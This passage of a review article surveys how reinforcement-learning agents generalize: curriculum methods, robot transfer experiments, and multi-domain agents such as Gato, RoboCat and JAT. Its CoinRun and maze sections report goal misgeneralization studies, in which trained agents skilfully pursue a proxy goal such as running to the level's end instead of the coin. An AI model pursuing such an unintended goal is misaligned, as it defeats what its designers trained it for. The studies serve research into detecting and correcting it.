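where p is the agent's success rate on the level. It is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, 0.09 at a success rate of 10% or 90%, and zero when the agent always fails or always succeeds. By default, their method tries the agent on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores. Half of the agent's training levels come from this set and half are random, and the method selects a new set after every 50 updates.

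This approach did better than PLR, ACCEL and random sampling on the levels where each method's agents performed worst, in both JaxNav and mazes. It also outperformed PLR and random sampling in XLand-MiniGrid. But it needs extra episodes, and the formula works only for tasks that end in clear success or failure.

A curriculum can be useful even if it relies on a biased estimate. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* also notes that value errors typically grow as an agent earns more reward, yet PLR clearly beat random sampling in its experiments with the Adaptive Agent. Random sampling may be much less effective in XLand, where a larger share of tasks is useless to the agent.

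Mead and colleagues responded to this criticism by designing a better estimate of regret. At any point in an episode, the reward so far plus the value of the current state indicates what the agent could achieve by getting there deliberately. If the game has no randomness and the values are accurate, this gives a lower limit on regret:

$$\mathrm{Regret} \;\geq\; \max_t \left[ \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} \gamma^k r_k + \gamma^t V(s_t) \right] - V(s_0)$$

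Suppose an agent expects 2 points at the start of a maze, then wanders into a spot from which it expects 8. Ignoring discounting, its regret is at least 6, even if it then gets lost and earns nothing. Older regret estimates depend on the agent doing better than predicted or achieving a high return, which is unlikely on the hardest levels. Because the agent's value estimates can be too optimistic in practice, Mead and colleagues score any level it has never solved as zero. Their estimate improved results for all the curricula they tested.

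### Easy levels and four-legged robots

A curriculum can also appear to work just because it starts with easier levels. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) tested this by training five simulated four-legged robots to walk on generated terrain, using 14 curricula and the same learning algorithm. Two of the curricula were controls that chose levels at random but made them easier. One set all the terrain to a tenth of its full difficulty, and the other varied the difficulty from level to level.

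The table shows success rates, in percent, for two of the robots, Go1 and Barkour. The random test levels were at a quarter of full difficulty. The unfamiliar terrain consisted of regular structures, such as stairs and trenches, that no agent had trained on.

| Curriculum | Go1, random levels | Go1, unfamiliar terrain | Barkour, random levels | Barkour, unfamiliar terrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, full range | 34.9 | 30.2 | 20.9 | 22.3 |
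| Random, easy only | 61.6 | 38.6 | 59.5 | 28.3 |
| Random, mixed difficulty | 61.2 | 42.5 | 36.4 | 34.2 |
| Up-and-down rule | 62.3 | 45.8 | 60.1 | 42.8 |
| PLR | 45.9 | 38.3 | 33.5 | 37.0 |
| PLR with learnability | 45.1 | 40.5 | 31.1 | 45.2 |
| ACCEL | 53.7 | 45.1 | 54.7 | 38.3 |
| PAIRED | 28.9 | 37.3 | 23.0 | 27.1 |

On random levels, training only on easy terrain worked about as well as the best curricula, which suggests that much of the curricula's advantage came from training on easier levels. But that test favors the easy control, because the random levels are close in difficulty to the ones it trained on. On unfamiliar terrain, the up-and-down rule beat the easy control by 7 points on Go1 and over 14 on Barkour, so adjusting the difficulty also helped.

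The up-and-down rule closely resembles Justesen and colleagues' method, but it tracks difficulty separately for each of 256 terrains. A terrain gets harder when at least half of the robots on it succeed, and easier when they cover less than half the distance they should. Once a terrain passes the highest difficulty, it restarts at a random difficulty, so the robots keep practising on easier terrain too.

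Across five robots and four sets of test levels, the up-and-down rule was the best method, or not significantly worse than the best, in 13 of 20 comparisons. The same was true of ACCEL in 11 comparisons, PAIRED in one, and random sampling from the full range in none. PAIRED used twice as much simulation, and its one success was on a robot for which all 14 curricula had similar results. Performance on Go1 and Barkour was still improving when training ended, so longer runs might change the order.

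### Choosing among imagined episodes

All of these methods need a generator or simulator that can produce levels on demand, but a researcher may have only recordings. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) used recordings to train a world model, a network that predicts the next image from recent images and actions. For each of seven Procgen games, they recorded a million steps of play on 200 levels. The agent then trained entirely inside the world model, while PLR chose which starting points and episode lengths to repeat.

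In all seven games, these agents did better on unseen real levels than agents trained on random imagined episodes. They averaged 6.20 against 5.36 in CoinRun, and 5.78 against 4.11 in Jumper. Standard PPO agents that Jiang and colleagues trained on 200 real levels averaged much higher in CoinRun, at 8.6, but about the same in Jumper, at 5.7. Güzel and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the imagined episodes depends on how diverse the recordings are.

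### Choosing from a broad pool

The best evidence that choosing levels well can replace training on a broader set comes from an experiment by Jiang and colleagues with MiniGrid mazes. Agents that used PLR on 6,000 levels scored higher on new mazes than agents that drew levels at random from the full supply of about 4 billion. But the 6,000 levels included roughly 1,000 of each difficulty, so the smaller set still covered the whole range. The result shows that an agent may need far fewer levels if it trains on them in a good order, but not that a narrow set would have been enough.

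The Adaptive Agent study suggests that selecting tasks and broadening the task pool work better together. It compared a smaller and a larger pool, using the task filter with both, and agents did better with the larger one. With 30 episodes for each accepted task, the agents could train on at most about 11 million tasks, a small fraction of even the smaller pool. The larger pool therefore probably helped by giving the filter more varied tasks to choose from.

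Selection also fails if useful tasks are too rare to find. Mead and colleagues used mazes with a locked door and a key. In most random mazes, the agent can walk around the door, so only a few teach it to use the key. Methods that choose among random levels worked in small mazes but failed in larger ones. Mead and colleagues instead used a generator that builds each maze as the agent explores it and earns rewards along the way, which makes it easier to train than PAIRED's. It did substantially better in the larger mazes, but its designers had to include keys and doors for it to produce levels that require a key.

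## The case that agents learn only what the generator varies

On a sceptical reading of the evidence, agents in every game learn to handle only what differs between their training levels, and they can rely on everything else staying the same. In Mead and colleagues' mazes, for example, agents could learn to use keys only because the generator included them. If only the layout varies, the agent becomes good at new layouts. More levels from the same generator add more layouts but no new kind of variation, so on this view no number of them would produce general skill.

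The CoinRun and Procgen results fit this view and the case for more levels equally well, because the test levels came from the same generator as the training levels. Researchers can tell the two views apart only by changing something that the generator kept fixed.

### From generated levels to human-made ones

Justesen and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive difficulty in four arcade-style games and also tested their agents on five human-made levels of each game. The agents trained on a new level every episode, and each generator could produce around 10^8 different levels at low difficulty and 10^24 at high difficulty.

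The table shows the better of the two training methods for each game. Scores are averages, with the share of the maximum possible score in brackets. The generated levels are at full difficulty.

| Game | Difficulty in training | New generated levels | Human-made levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solarfox | Fixed | 32.4 (63%) | 28.4 (62%) |
| Zelda | Adaptive | 4.5 (66%) | 2.4 (29%) |
| Boulderdash | Fixed | 8.3 (28%) | 7.0 (14%) |
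| Frogs | Adaptive | 0.57 (57%) | 0 (0%) |

Skill carried over almost completely in Solarfox but not at all in Frogs, though the Solarfox result comes from a single training run. To find out why, the researchers generated 1,000 levels of each game and plotted them with the human-made levels on a two-dimensional map, where similar levels lie close together.

Solarfox's generator places some gems in one part of the screen and copies the pattern to the rest. The generated levels contain green gems, blue gems or both, and the human-made levels fell within the single-colour groups. In Boulderdash, the human-made levels all lay far from the generated ones, which were more varied and cave-like. The Boulderdash agents also played poorly on generated levels, often dying early, so their low scores on human-made levels are only partly a failure of transfer.

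The Frogs generator makes each row between the start and the goal a road, a river or forest. One human-made level has a river on the starting row, which the generator never produces. That could explain why the agents failed on that level, but they failed on all five human-made levels, and the researchers could not say exactly why. In Zelda, the human-made levels did not stand out on the map, yet the agents' share of the maximum score fell by more than half. A map based on object positions can evidently omit differences that affect an agent's performance.

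Agents trained on four of the five human-made Zelda levels averaged 1.91 on the fifth after 60 million steps, while agents trained for as long on an endless supply of generated levels with adaptive difficulty averaged 0.96. On new generated levels, the agents trained on human-made levels averaged 2.37, and those trained on generated levels averaged 4.28. None of these scores is close to the maximum, and the first comparison rests on one level. On that level, though, training on four human-made levels worked at least as well as training on an unlimited number of generated ones.

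### The coin that never moved

In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right of the level, so an agent that runs right and dodges obstacles earns the same reward as one that looks for the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested which behavior agents learn. They trained agents with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

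The researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in the new setting but uses them in pursuit of something other than what its training rewarded. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, express the idea formally:

$$\pi|_{\text{train}} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\text{train}} \approx \pi^{R}|_{\text{train}}, \qquad \pi|_{\text{test}} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\text{test}} \not\approx \pi^{R}|_{\text{test}}$$

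Here π is the agent's policy, R is the intended reward (for getting the coin), R' is an alternative reward (for reaching the right-hand end), and π^R and π^{R'} are the policies that maximize R and R' respectively. These two policies behave alike on the training levels and differently on the test levels. If both goals earn full reward on every level the generator can produce, more levels give the agent no evidence about which goal is intended.

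An agent that runs right will hit many coins by accident, so its collection rate needs a baseline for comparison. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 new levels with randomly placed coins. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A script that ignored the screen and chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right collected it in 55.50%. The agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could easily explain the difference of 3.63 percentage points. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

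Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, an agent that acts as if the coin were invisible. Their trained agents missed the coin somewhat less often than this baseline, so they may have responded to the coin a little.

In further tests, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. But its value estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to that estimate. So one part of the network had learned to move right and another to predict reward at the wall, and neither depended on the coin.

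Agents missed the coin much less often in the test when 2% of the training levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000, had randomly placed coins, and larger shares helped further. An agent that runs past a randomly placed coin gets no reward, while going for the coin works in every level, so training on this mix favours the intended goal.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which the training levels had coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level. The resulting agent could also collect coins well outside that range, so varying the coin's position a little was enough for it to learn that the position could vary. This result counts against the strictest version of the sceptical view.

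In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent had to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner during training. When the cheese was moved, the agent still went to the corner. The researchers then trained new agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner, making the region larger for each agent. Performance on fully random mazes improved, but agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, perhaps because heading there still brought them close to the cheese.

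Sometimes training leaves the right behaviour unclear. In another maze, agents learned to reach a yellow line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time. Training favoured neither colour nor shape, so the choice reflects the learner's own tendencies. A designer who wanted agents to follow shape would have needed to vary the colour during training.

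Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the CoinRun agent without giving it any reward in the new levels. Their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, and a separate algorithm compared scenes from those levels with the rewarded and unrewarded scenes from training. The algorithm produced two candidate goals, one for the coin and one for the end of the level. A person chose between them from two images, and the agent then trained on the chosen goal and collected the coin in 71.70% of new levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two goals, without human input, collected it in 65.42%. Both agents did better than the original, but only after seeing levels where the coin and the end of the level were in different places.

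### Variety and the features inside the network

*Understanding RL Vision* looked for a similar limit inside the network. Features are the patterns that parts of a network respond to, and a feature is interpretable if a person can tell what it detects, such as a saw or an enemy. According to the paper's diversity hypothesis, interpretable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if and only if the game levels used in training vary enough at that level of abstraction. The reasoning is that a network doesn't need to learn a general saw detector if it can memorize where the saws are. Variety doesn't guarantee such a detector, because the feature also has to be useful for the task.

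CoinRun's generator randomizes only the layout of a fixed set of objects, and the agent's network was easiest to understand at the level where the generator created variety. The researchers found interpretable features mostly in the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which located objects. Features in the earlier layers seemed to be mainly memorized arrangements of colours, of which the game has only a handful. The later layers mixed combinations of objects in ways that were hard to decipher, which the researchers connected to the game's few, unchanging rules.

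To test the hypothesis, the researchers chose seven different numbers of training levels and trained two agents on each. Two people then rated eight features from each network without being told how many levels it had trained on. They checked whether each feature consistently focused on the same kind of object and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense. For each number of levels, the table averages the two agents' scores and all four sets of ratings.

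| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% |

All the agents completed over 99% of their training levels. When an agent was trained on 100 levels, its value estimate rose smoothly as it crossed the level, apparently because the network had memorized how much time was left. Its features also focused on irrelevant background objects. Raileanu and Fergus later attributed overfitting in Procgen to the same kind of memorization.

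The ratings are rough. For the 100-level agents, they ranged from 4% to 53%, and a rater could sometimes guess from the smooth value estimates that an agent had trained on few levels. The researchers also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, and they called their hypothesis "highly unproven". The experiment changed only the number of levels, so the claim that features depend on the kind of variety relies on the comparison between layers of the network.

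The researchers also tried generating new images for the game's objects to add variety. They hoped this would improve a method that creates pictures of what a feature detects, but it made no noticeable difference. CoinRun requires little visual ability, and a network can solve it by picking out small groups of pixels even when the images vary. Adding variety to a generator may therefore achieve little if the agent can ignore it and still succeed.

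### Chasms, ramps and tools

XLand's generator varied goals as well as layouts but kept some things fixed. Stooke and colleagues describe several hand-written tasks in which their final agent earned no reward.

In the gap tasks, the agent must build a ramp across a chasm to reach an object. Instead it falls in and cannot get out. The training worlds never contained a place the agent could not escape, so it had never had to avoid one.

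The agent also failed when it had to build several ramps to climb between unconnected floors. No training task had required it to build a ramp.

In another task, the agent had to get a second player onto a particular floor. That player's goal was to stay near the agent, so the agent could have led it there, but it would first have had to discover that goal by moving around and watching what happened. Training probably gave it little reason to learn this, because goals of this type are usually impossible when the other player doesn't cooperate, so the task filter would have removed most of them. The agent learned to lure the other player only when it was fine-tuned.

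Despite these failures, the agent did improvise a ramp from a slab. The training generator could not have produced a world that needed one, so the agent's skill extended beyond what varied in training. However, the agent overcame this new obstacle by combining things it had already done in training: throwing objects, using the freezing gadget and climbing slopes.

The failures with several ramps suggest that this success came more from throwing things around than from understanding ramps. If building one ramp depends on a lucky throw that happens in, say, one episode out of five, an agent would build two in only about one out of 25. An agent that understood how to build a ramp should find the second no harder than the first. The gap tasks also show how much this kind of trial and error depends on mistakes being reversible. An agent can keep throwing slabs at a ledge until one lands well,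 but it can't try again after falling into a chasm.

The Adaptive Agent had more varied rules and several tries at each task, but it too failed where training offered almost no relevant practice. In the Spacer Tool task, two objects have to end up close together, but either one disappears if the player lifts or touches it. The solution is to push them with a third object, which human players managed to do but the agent did not. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* notes that using one object as a tool to move another is extremely rare in XLand.

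To test whether the agent had failed because it never thought of the solution, the researchers had an expert human player complete the task on the agent's first try, so that the demonstration was in the agent's memory when it took over. The agent still failed. A copy fine-tuned on the hand-made tasks also failed. The same happened in Transform to Transport, where the player has to turn a fragile object into something it can carry, then turn it back. The researchers suggested that both tasks were too different from anything in training.

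Demonstrations did help with simpler tasks. In one, the agent had to find a yellow cube down the right-hand path but tended to go left, towards a black cube. After one demonstration, it went to the yellow cube and scored close to the maximum. The agent could learn where to go from a demonstration because it could already walk there, but it could not learn a skill it lacked this way.

### Varying scenes and objects separately

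Any success can easily be explained afterward as something the generator covered, and any failure as something it left out. Results on the hand-written XLand tasks are especially easy to explain this way, because the tasks differ from training in several ways at once and some would be hard for any agent. The moved-coin experiment is better evidence, because the researchers changed only the coin's position and then added the missing variation back to training in measured amounts.

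Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, ran a similar test of variety in scenes and in objects, using a simulated robot arm that has to pick up household objects. They started from π0.5, a pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements and initially succeeded on about 30% of the tasks. They trained it further on 1, 4, 8 or 16 scenes with the same object, a box, or on 1, 4 or 8 objects with one scene each. They then tested the trained models on eight new scenes with a box and on eight new objects.

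One of their methods, best-of-N, leaves the pretrained model unchanged. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate how well an action will turn out. The model proposes 32 actions at a time, and the robot carries out the one the critic rates highest.

With this method, adding scenes raised success in new scenes by 36.5 percentage points. On new objects, training with few scenes made the robot worse than the original model, and adding more scenes only recovered that loss. By contrast, when the number of training objects varied, the robot did worse than the original model on new objects with one or four training objects but better with eight.

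The model itself never changed and could still propose the same grasps as before, so the early drop must have come from the critic choosing badly among them. A critic trained on a box, or on a box and three other objects, apparently learns to rate actions that suit those objects highly, even for objects they don't suit. Further training on only a few objects can therefore give worse results than no further training, and a researcher who stopped at four objects would have concluded that practice with some objects does not help with others.

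Eight is not a general threshold, however. The researchers tried only three numbers of objects, and the last four they added were a boiler, a ladle, a pot and a spoon. Some of these resemble the test objects, which included a bowl, a fork and a knife, so the improvement may have come from covering the right shapes rather than from the number itself. Other results in the study also suggest that shape matters. A critic trained on a spatula helped the robot pick up a knife more than a critic trained on a box did. In a larger experiment, success with wine bottles rose from 24% to 44% when the training set grew from 64 to 144 tasks and gained bottle-like objects such as soap dispensers.

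With eight training tasks of each kind, variety helped most along the dimension that varied. Robots trained on eight scenes did 6.6 points better in new scenes than those trained on eight objects, which did 9.4 points better on new objects. The sceptical view predicts this, but variety in one dimension could also help in the other. The researchers also used OGPO, a stronger method that trains the model itself to produce actions the critic rates highly. With OGPO, adding objects raised success above the original model's level on both new objects and new scenes, while even 16 scenes barely did so on new objects.

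Korniak and colleagues' explanation for the difference is that a new scene mostly changes what the robot sees, while a new object often needs a different grasp. Part of the advantage may also come from the experiment's design. Each object came with its own scene, so adding objects may have added new surroundings too.

The benefit disappeared when the tasks had less in common. In LIBERO, another set of simulated robot tasks, the unseen tasks often differed from the training tasks in their movements, goals and arrangements of objects. After training on as many as 64 tasks, best-of-N did no better on unseen ones than the original model, and training the model to copy its own successful attempts made it substantially worse.

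## Training one network on unrelated domains: Gato and its successors

In Korniak and colleagues' robot experiments, training on more tasks stopped helping once the tasks had little in common. The same could be true of Gato, which was trained on a much larger scale, with tasks ranging from Atari games to captioning photographs. The hope was that a network trained on so many domains would learn features useful in all of them, and would therefore need less training to learn a new task. But it might only store many separate skills, in which case training on Atari games would not help it control a robot arm and might use up capacity needed for the arm.

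The evidence partly supports each view. Training on extra domains mostly helped when they resembled the new task in what the agent saw or controlled. Otherwise it usually made no difference, and it sometimes hurt performance.

### One sequence for everything

In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) tested whether one agent could become capable at many tasks and then learn others from a little extra data. They expected that enlarging the network and continually broadening its training data would produce such an agent.

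Their first problem was that the domains have no common format. An Atari agent sees images and presses buttons, while a robot arm reads its joint angles and outputs continuous movements. Gato converts everything into tokens, the small units that a language model processes:

- Text becomes word fragments, numbered from 0 to 31,999.
- Images become squares of 16 by 16 pixels, read row by row. A small network turns each square into a vector.
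- Button presses and other whole numbers become tokens from 0 to 1,023.
- Joint angles, movements and other continuous values go onto a scale from −1 to 1, which has 1,024 equal bins. The bins have the numbers 32,000 to 33,023.

For example, a movement of 0.5 lies three quarters of the way from −1 to 1, so it falls in bin 768 and becomes token 32,768.

Each step of an episode then consists of the observation tokens, a separator and the action tokens, and the steps follow one another in order. A Transformer with 1.18 billion parameters reads up to 1,024 tokens at a time and learns to predict the next one. Training minimizes

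$$L = -\sum_{l} m_l \, \log p(s_l \mid s_1, \dots, s_{l-1})$$

where s_l is the token at position l, and m_l is 1 if that token is text or part of an action and 0 otherwise. Gato therefore learns to write text and choose actions, but not to predict what it will see next. When it plays a game, it generates the tokens of an action one by one, a program converts them back into a button press, and the next observation joins the sequence.

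Gato receives no task label, and several tasks in the same domain can look alike at first. Reed and colleagues therefore began each control test with part of a successful demonstration of the same task. A quarter of the training sequences also started with such an example.

### Imitation instead of trial and error

Gato learned entirely by imitation rather than by trial and error. In most domains, Reed and colleagues trained specialist agents with reinforcement learning, recorded their play, and kept the episodes that earned at least 80% of the specialist's best sustained score. These recordings made up about 85% of Gato's training mix, and text and captioned images made up the rest.

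Gato's main scores measure how well one network can copy hundreds of experts on tasks it trained on, not whether it can discover a skill or apply it somewhere new. This limits any comparison with XLand, where agents had to work out for themselves how to meet a goal and then faced goals that were absent from training.

Gato was good at imitating experts. It scored above 50% on more than 450 of its 604 tasks, on a scale where random play scores 0% and the expert scores 100%. Its average score varied greatly between domains.

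| Domain | Average score, % of expert |
|---|---|
| BabyAI (written instructions in a grid world) | 93.2 |
| DeepMind Lab (3D navigation) | 91.4 |
| Meta-World (simulated robot arm) | 87.0 |
| Control Suite (simulated bodies), from joint readings | 63.6 |
| Procgen | 60.8 |
| Block stacking, simulated | 58.0 |
| Atari | 30.9 |
| Control Suite, from images | 26.3 |

DeepMind Lab supplied 254 of the tasks, so the overall count depends heavily on that domain. The two Control Suite rows suggest that Gato was much worse at controlling a body from images than from joint readings. Image input alone cannot explain the difficulty, since DeepMind Lab also uses images.

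Gato matched or beat the average human score on 23 Atari games. Reed and colleagues also trained a network of the same size on Atari alone, and it matched or beat the human average on 44 of 51 games. On the other seven, the recorded experts had not reached the human average either. Sharing the network with other domains therefore seems to have made Gato considerably worse at Atari.

Limited capacity is a more likely cause than a shortage of Atari data. Reed and colleagues compared networks with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters, and the larger ones did better after the same amount of training data. They had kept Gato small so that it could control a real robot without delay, and they expected a larger version to do better at Atari. Gato probably had enough Atari data. Judging by the size of the training run and Atari's share of it, Gato went through its Atari recordings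 about 40 times, although the Atari-only network may have gone through them more often.

### Four tasks held out of training

To test whether broad training helps with new tasks, Reed and colleagues trained Gato without any data from four tasks, then fine-tuned it on between one and 1,000 demonstrations of each. They would have preferred Gato to learn each task from a demonstration placed at the start of its input. But its 1,024-token context may hold only a few steps of a game with images, and such demonstrations made no significant difference in early tests on new environments.

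They compared four starting points, using the 364-million-parameter version to save computing:

1. a network pretrained on all the data
2. a network pretrained only on data from the same domain as the new task
3. a network pretrained only on text and images, with no control tasks
4. an untrained network

The full mix also contains the data from the new task's own domain, so the difference between the first two networks shows what the other domains added.

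| New task | Domain | All data compared with same domain only | Text and images compared with no pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole: swing a pole upright on a cart | Control Suite | Better | No benefit |
| Assembly with a robot arm | Meta-World | Slightly better | Worse |
| Collect apples in the right order | DeepMind Lab | No visible benefit | Better |
| Boxing | Atari | Neither beat an untrained network | Did not beat an untrained network |

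In the apple task, the agent has to collect green apples before a gold one. Pretraining on DeepMind Lab alone brought it close to the maximum reward of 19, which left little room for other domains to improve the result. Pretraining on text and images probably helped here because the scenes look fairly natural, so features learned from captioned photographs could be useful. Cartpole and assembly involve no images, and learning to describe photographs made no difference on cartpole and slowed learning on assembly.

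On Boxing, the untrained network seemed to do better than all three pretrained ones, including the one pretrained only on other Atari games. Reed and colleagues suggested that Boxing looks too different from the rest of the data for pretraining to help. They also cited a 2016 study by Rusu and colleagues, which found transfer between Atari games difficult because the games differ so much in appearance, controls and strategy.

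The cartpole and assembly results are the best evidence in the study that extra domains help. But the full mix included several close relatives of these two tasks, such as walking bodies with different sets of limbs and other simulated robot arms, and the gain may have come entirely from those. The researchers would have had to remove one domain at a time to show that Atari or text contributed anything. The sample of four tasks is also small.

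### What the robot arm gained

Reed and colleagues ran a similar comparison on simulated block stacking, and broad pretraining did worse. A robot arm has to put a red block on a blue one and ignore a green one, and the test uses block shapes absent from pretraining. The network pretrained only on stacking did best overall. After one demonstration, it matched an agent trained on 35,000 expert episodes with the test shapes, and with more demonstrations it surpassed that agent. Even a network pretrained only on the Control Suite beat the one pretrained on everything, both without fine-tuning and after extensive fine-tuning. The researchers suspected that Gato was not using what it had learned from text when it adapted to the robot.

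Gato's best-known robot result came from stacking a blue block on a green one, a task that no robot recording in the pretraining data had shown. The researchers fine-tuned the full-sized Gato on 500 demonstrations from a real robot, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes to collect, along with some simulated ones. Gato then succeeded in 60% of attempts, while a network trained from scratch succeeded in only one of 200. That network would move to the blue block and occasionally place it on the green one, but it almost never built a stable stack.

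This difference shows the value of pretraining, but not of pretraining on unrelated domains. Gato had already trained on about 400,000 successful stacking episodes, most of them simulated. It could already grasp a block and set it down, and mainly had to learn which block to pick up. A network pretrained only on stacking might have done as well or better, as one did in simulation, but the blue-on-green test did not include such a network.

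### Forty-one Atari games in one network

*Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022) reports more encouraging evidence of transfer between Atari games than the Boxing result. The team trained one network with 200 million parameters on recordings from 41 games and held out five others: Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Space Invaders and Star Gunner.

The recordings came from DQN agents at every stage of their training, so they included a great deal of bad play. A network that simply copied them would often play badly too. Lee and colleagues' network instead predicts the return R that the player is heading for, then an action that fits that return. During play, it leans towards high returns by choosing R with probability

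$$P(R \mid \text{expert}) \;\propto\; P(R)\, \exp\!\left(\kappa \, \frac{R - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}\right)$$

P(R) is the network's estimate of how likely the return R is, R_low and R_high are the lowest and highest possible returns, and κ is 10. If returns run from −20 to 100, every extra 12 points multiplies the weight by about 2.7. A return still has little chance of being chosen if its P(R) is close to zero. In 31 of the 41 games, the network using this method outscored a similar one that only imitated the recordings.

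Its score averaged 126% of the human level over the middle half of the games, compared with 101% for the play in the recordings. Networks trained on a single game still did best, and Gato was likewise less skilled than a set of specialists.

The researchers then fine-tuned on 1% of the recordings for each of the five new games. They tried five ways of pretraining on the other 41 games, and all of them beat a network trained from scratch with CQL, a method for reinforcement learning from recordings. Four of the five also learn differently from CQL, so their results don't isolate the effect of pretraining. The fifth was CQL itself, so its advantage can only have come from pretraining on the other games.

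Lee and colleagues chose the held-out games to represent familiar types, such as mazes, ball games and shooters. Most of these games probably resemble some of the 41 training games, which may be why pretraining helped on them but not on Boxing. Larger versions of Lee and colleagues' network adapted better to new games, while large CQL networks did sharply worse. The researchers trained each network only once, and they cautioned that Atari games all share the same controls and image format. They left open whether such a network could play a new game zero-shot.

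### RoboCat and transfer between robots

*RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023) kept Gato's architecture and size but limited the tasks to handling objects with robot arms. The agent trained on 240 tasks, such as stacking blocks, lifting fruit and fitting gears onto pegs, with two types of arm in simulation and in reality. It takes an image of the finished task as its goal. Its image encoder was also trained on photographs and Atari screens, but the agent learned actions only from robots.

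To test the effect of breadth, the researchers trained a second network of the same size, RoboCat-lim, on only some of the stacking and building tasks. RoboCat did better than RoboCat-lim on those tasks, even though it had many others to learn. It also adapted better to new tasks that involved putting fruit into a bowl and taking it out. These results are clear evidence of positive transfer between tasks, but it is less clear whether the transfer came from the amount of data or its variety, because RoboCat had more of both.

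Transfer to a different robot depended on how much the robots had in common. In simulation, RoboCat-lim could stack a set of shapes with a Sawyer arm after training on that set only with a Panda arm. But it scored zero on a KUKA arm with a three-fingered hand, which has different controls and sensor readings and twice as many movements to coordinate. Fine-tuning raised its success rate to 69%. The full RoboCat reached 86% on the same task after 1,000 demonstrations.

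The researchers also repeated Gato's blue-on-green test. With the same 500 real demonstrations, RoboCat-lim succeeded in 88% of attempts, against Gato's 60%. Gato also had simulated demonstrations but had not trained with these block shapes, so the choice of domains is not the only cause of the difference. On a standard stacking test with familiar shapes, RoboCat averaged 80%, Gato 78% and a network trained only to stack 79%. RoboCat did much better than Gato on one set of shapes (87% against 58%) and much worse on another (68% against 96%).

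Pretraining on images was a poor substitute for training on robot data. Bousmalis and colleagues tried 59 networks pretrained on images and used the best two as baselines. These two did very badly when given 1,000 demonstrations of each new task, while RoboCat did well with 500.

Training on many domains also required a large enough network. A RoboCat with 364 million parameters was about as good as the full-size version at stacking, but much worse at harder tasks. It was also worse at building towers than networks that had each trained on a single task. Gato's comparisons of pretraining data used a network of this size too, so extra domains might have done less harm in a larger one.

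*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) reports a more recent case of transfer between bodies. Its robot model, DreamZero, completed an average of 38.3% of the steps in nine tasks absent from its training. The designers then added 72 video recordings of other bodies doing the same tasks. Average progress rose to 55.4% with 20 minutes of video from a different robot and to 54.3% with 12 minutes from people. The standard errors are between 7 and 11 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Because the videos showed the test tasks, the experiment tests whether the model can learn a task by watching another body, not whether practising different tasks helps.

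### An open version of Gato

DeepMind did not release Gato's network or all of its data. *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (Gallouédec, Beeching et al., 2024) introduced an open counterpart, JAT, with less than a sixth as many parameters. JAT compresses each observation into a single vector instead of many tokens, so it can take in 19 times as many steps of an Atari game at once. It also learns to predict observations, which Gato does not. In a trial on six tasks, learning to predict observations raised the average score from 94.5% to 99.1% of the expert's, but only when the prediction had a small weight in training.

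JAT's strengths and weaknesses resemble Gato's. JAT averaged 31.1% of the expert score on Atari, compared with Gato's 30.9%, and 86.2% on BabyAI, compared with 93.2%. It was well behind Gato on Meta-World, at 62.8% compared with 87.0%. Gallouédec and colleagues advised great caution about these comparisons because the two studies used different experts and partly different tasks.

Some of the Meta-World failures may come from combining tasks in one network. Meta-World's tasks all have the same kinds of observations and actions, and JAT receives no demonstration at the start of an episode. It failed completely at some of these tasks, including basketball, possibly because it could not identify the task. BabyAI's tasks are very similar to one another, and JAT reached 90% of the expert score on them in the first 30,000 of its 250,000 training steps. The researchers suspected positive transfer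 between the BabyAI tasks but had no proof.

Gallouédec and colleagues also wrote that they knew of no work showing that agents of this kind generalize across domains. In Gato's cartpole experiment, the extra domains made fine-tuning on demonstrations more effective, but no behaviour learned in one domain appeared unprompted in another, so the result does not really contradict them.

### Many domains with reinforcement learning

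Gato, RoboCat and JAT all learned by imitation, which avoids a difficulty of learning many domains at once by trial and error. A change to the weights that improves one task may make another worse, and the data shifts as the agent's behaviour changes. Lee and colleagues met this problem on Atari, where a single agent that learned all the games by playing them did clearly worse than their network trained on recordings.

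Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the choice of learning algorithm can reduce the problem. They used reinforcement learning to train one agent across the ten domains of MMBench, which include walking, handling objects and simple games. Their method, MR.Q, also trains the network to predict the next state, the reward and whether the episode will end. These predictions give the network much more to learn from than rewards alone, and they shape the features that all the tasks share.

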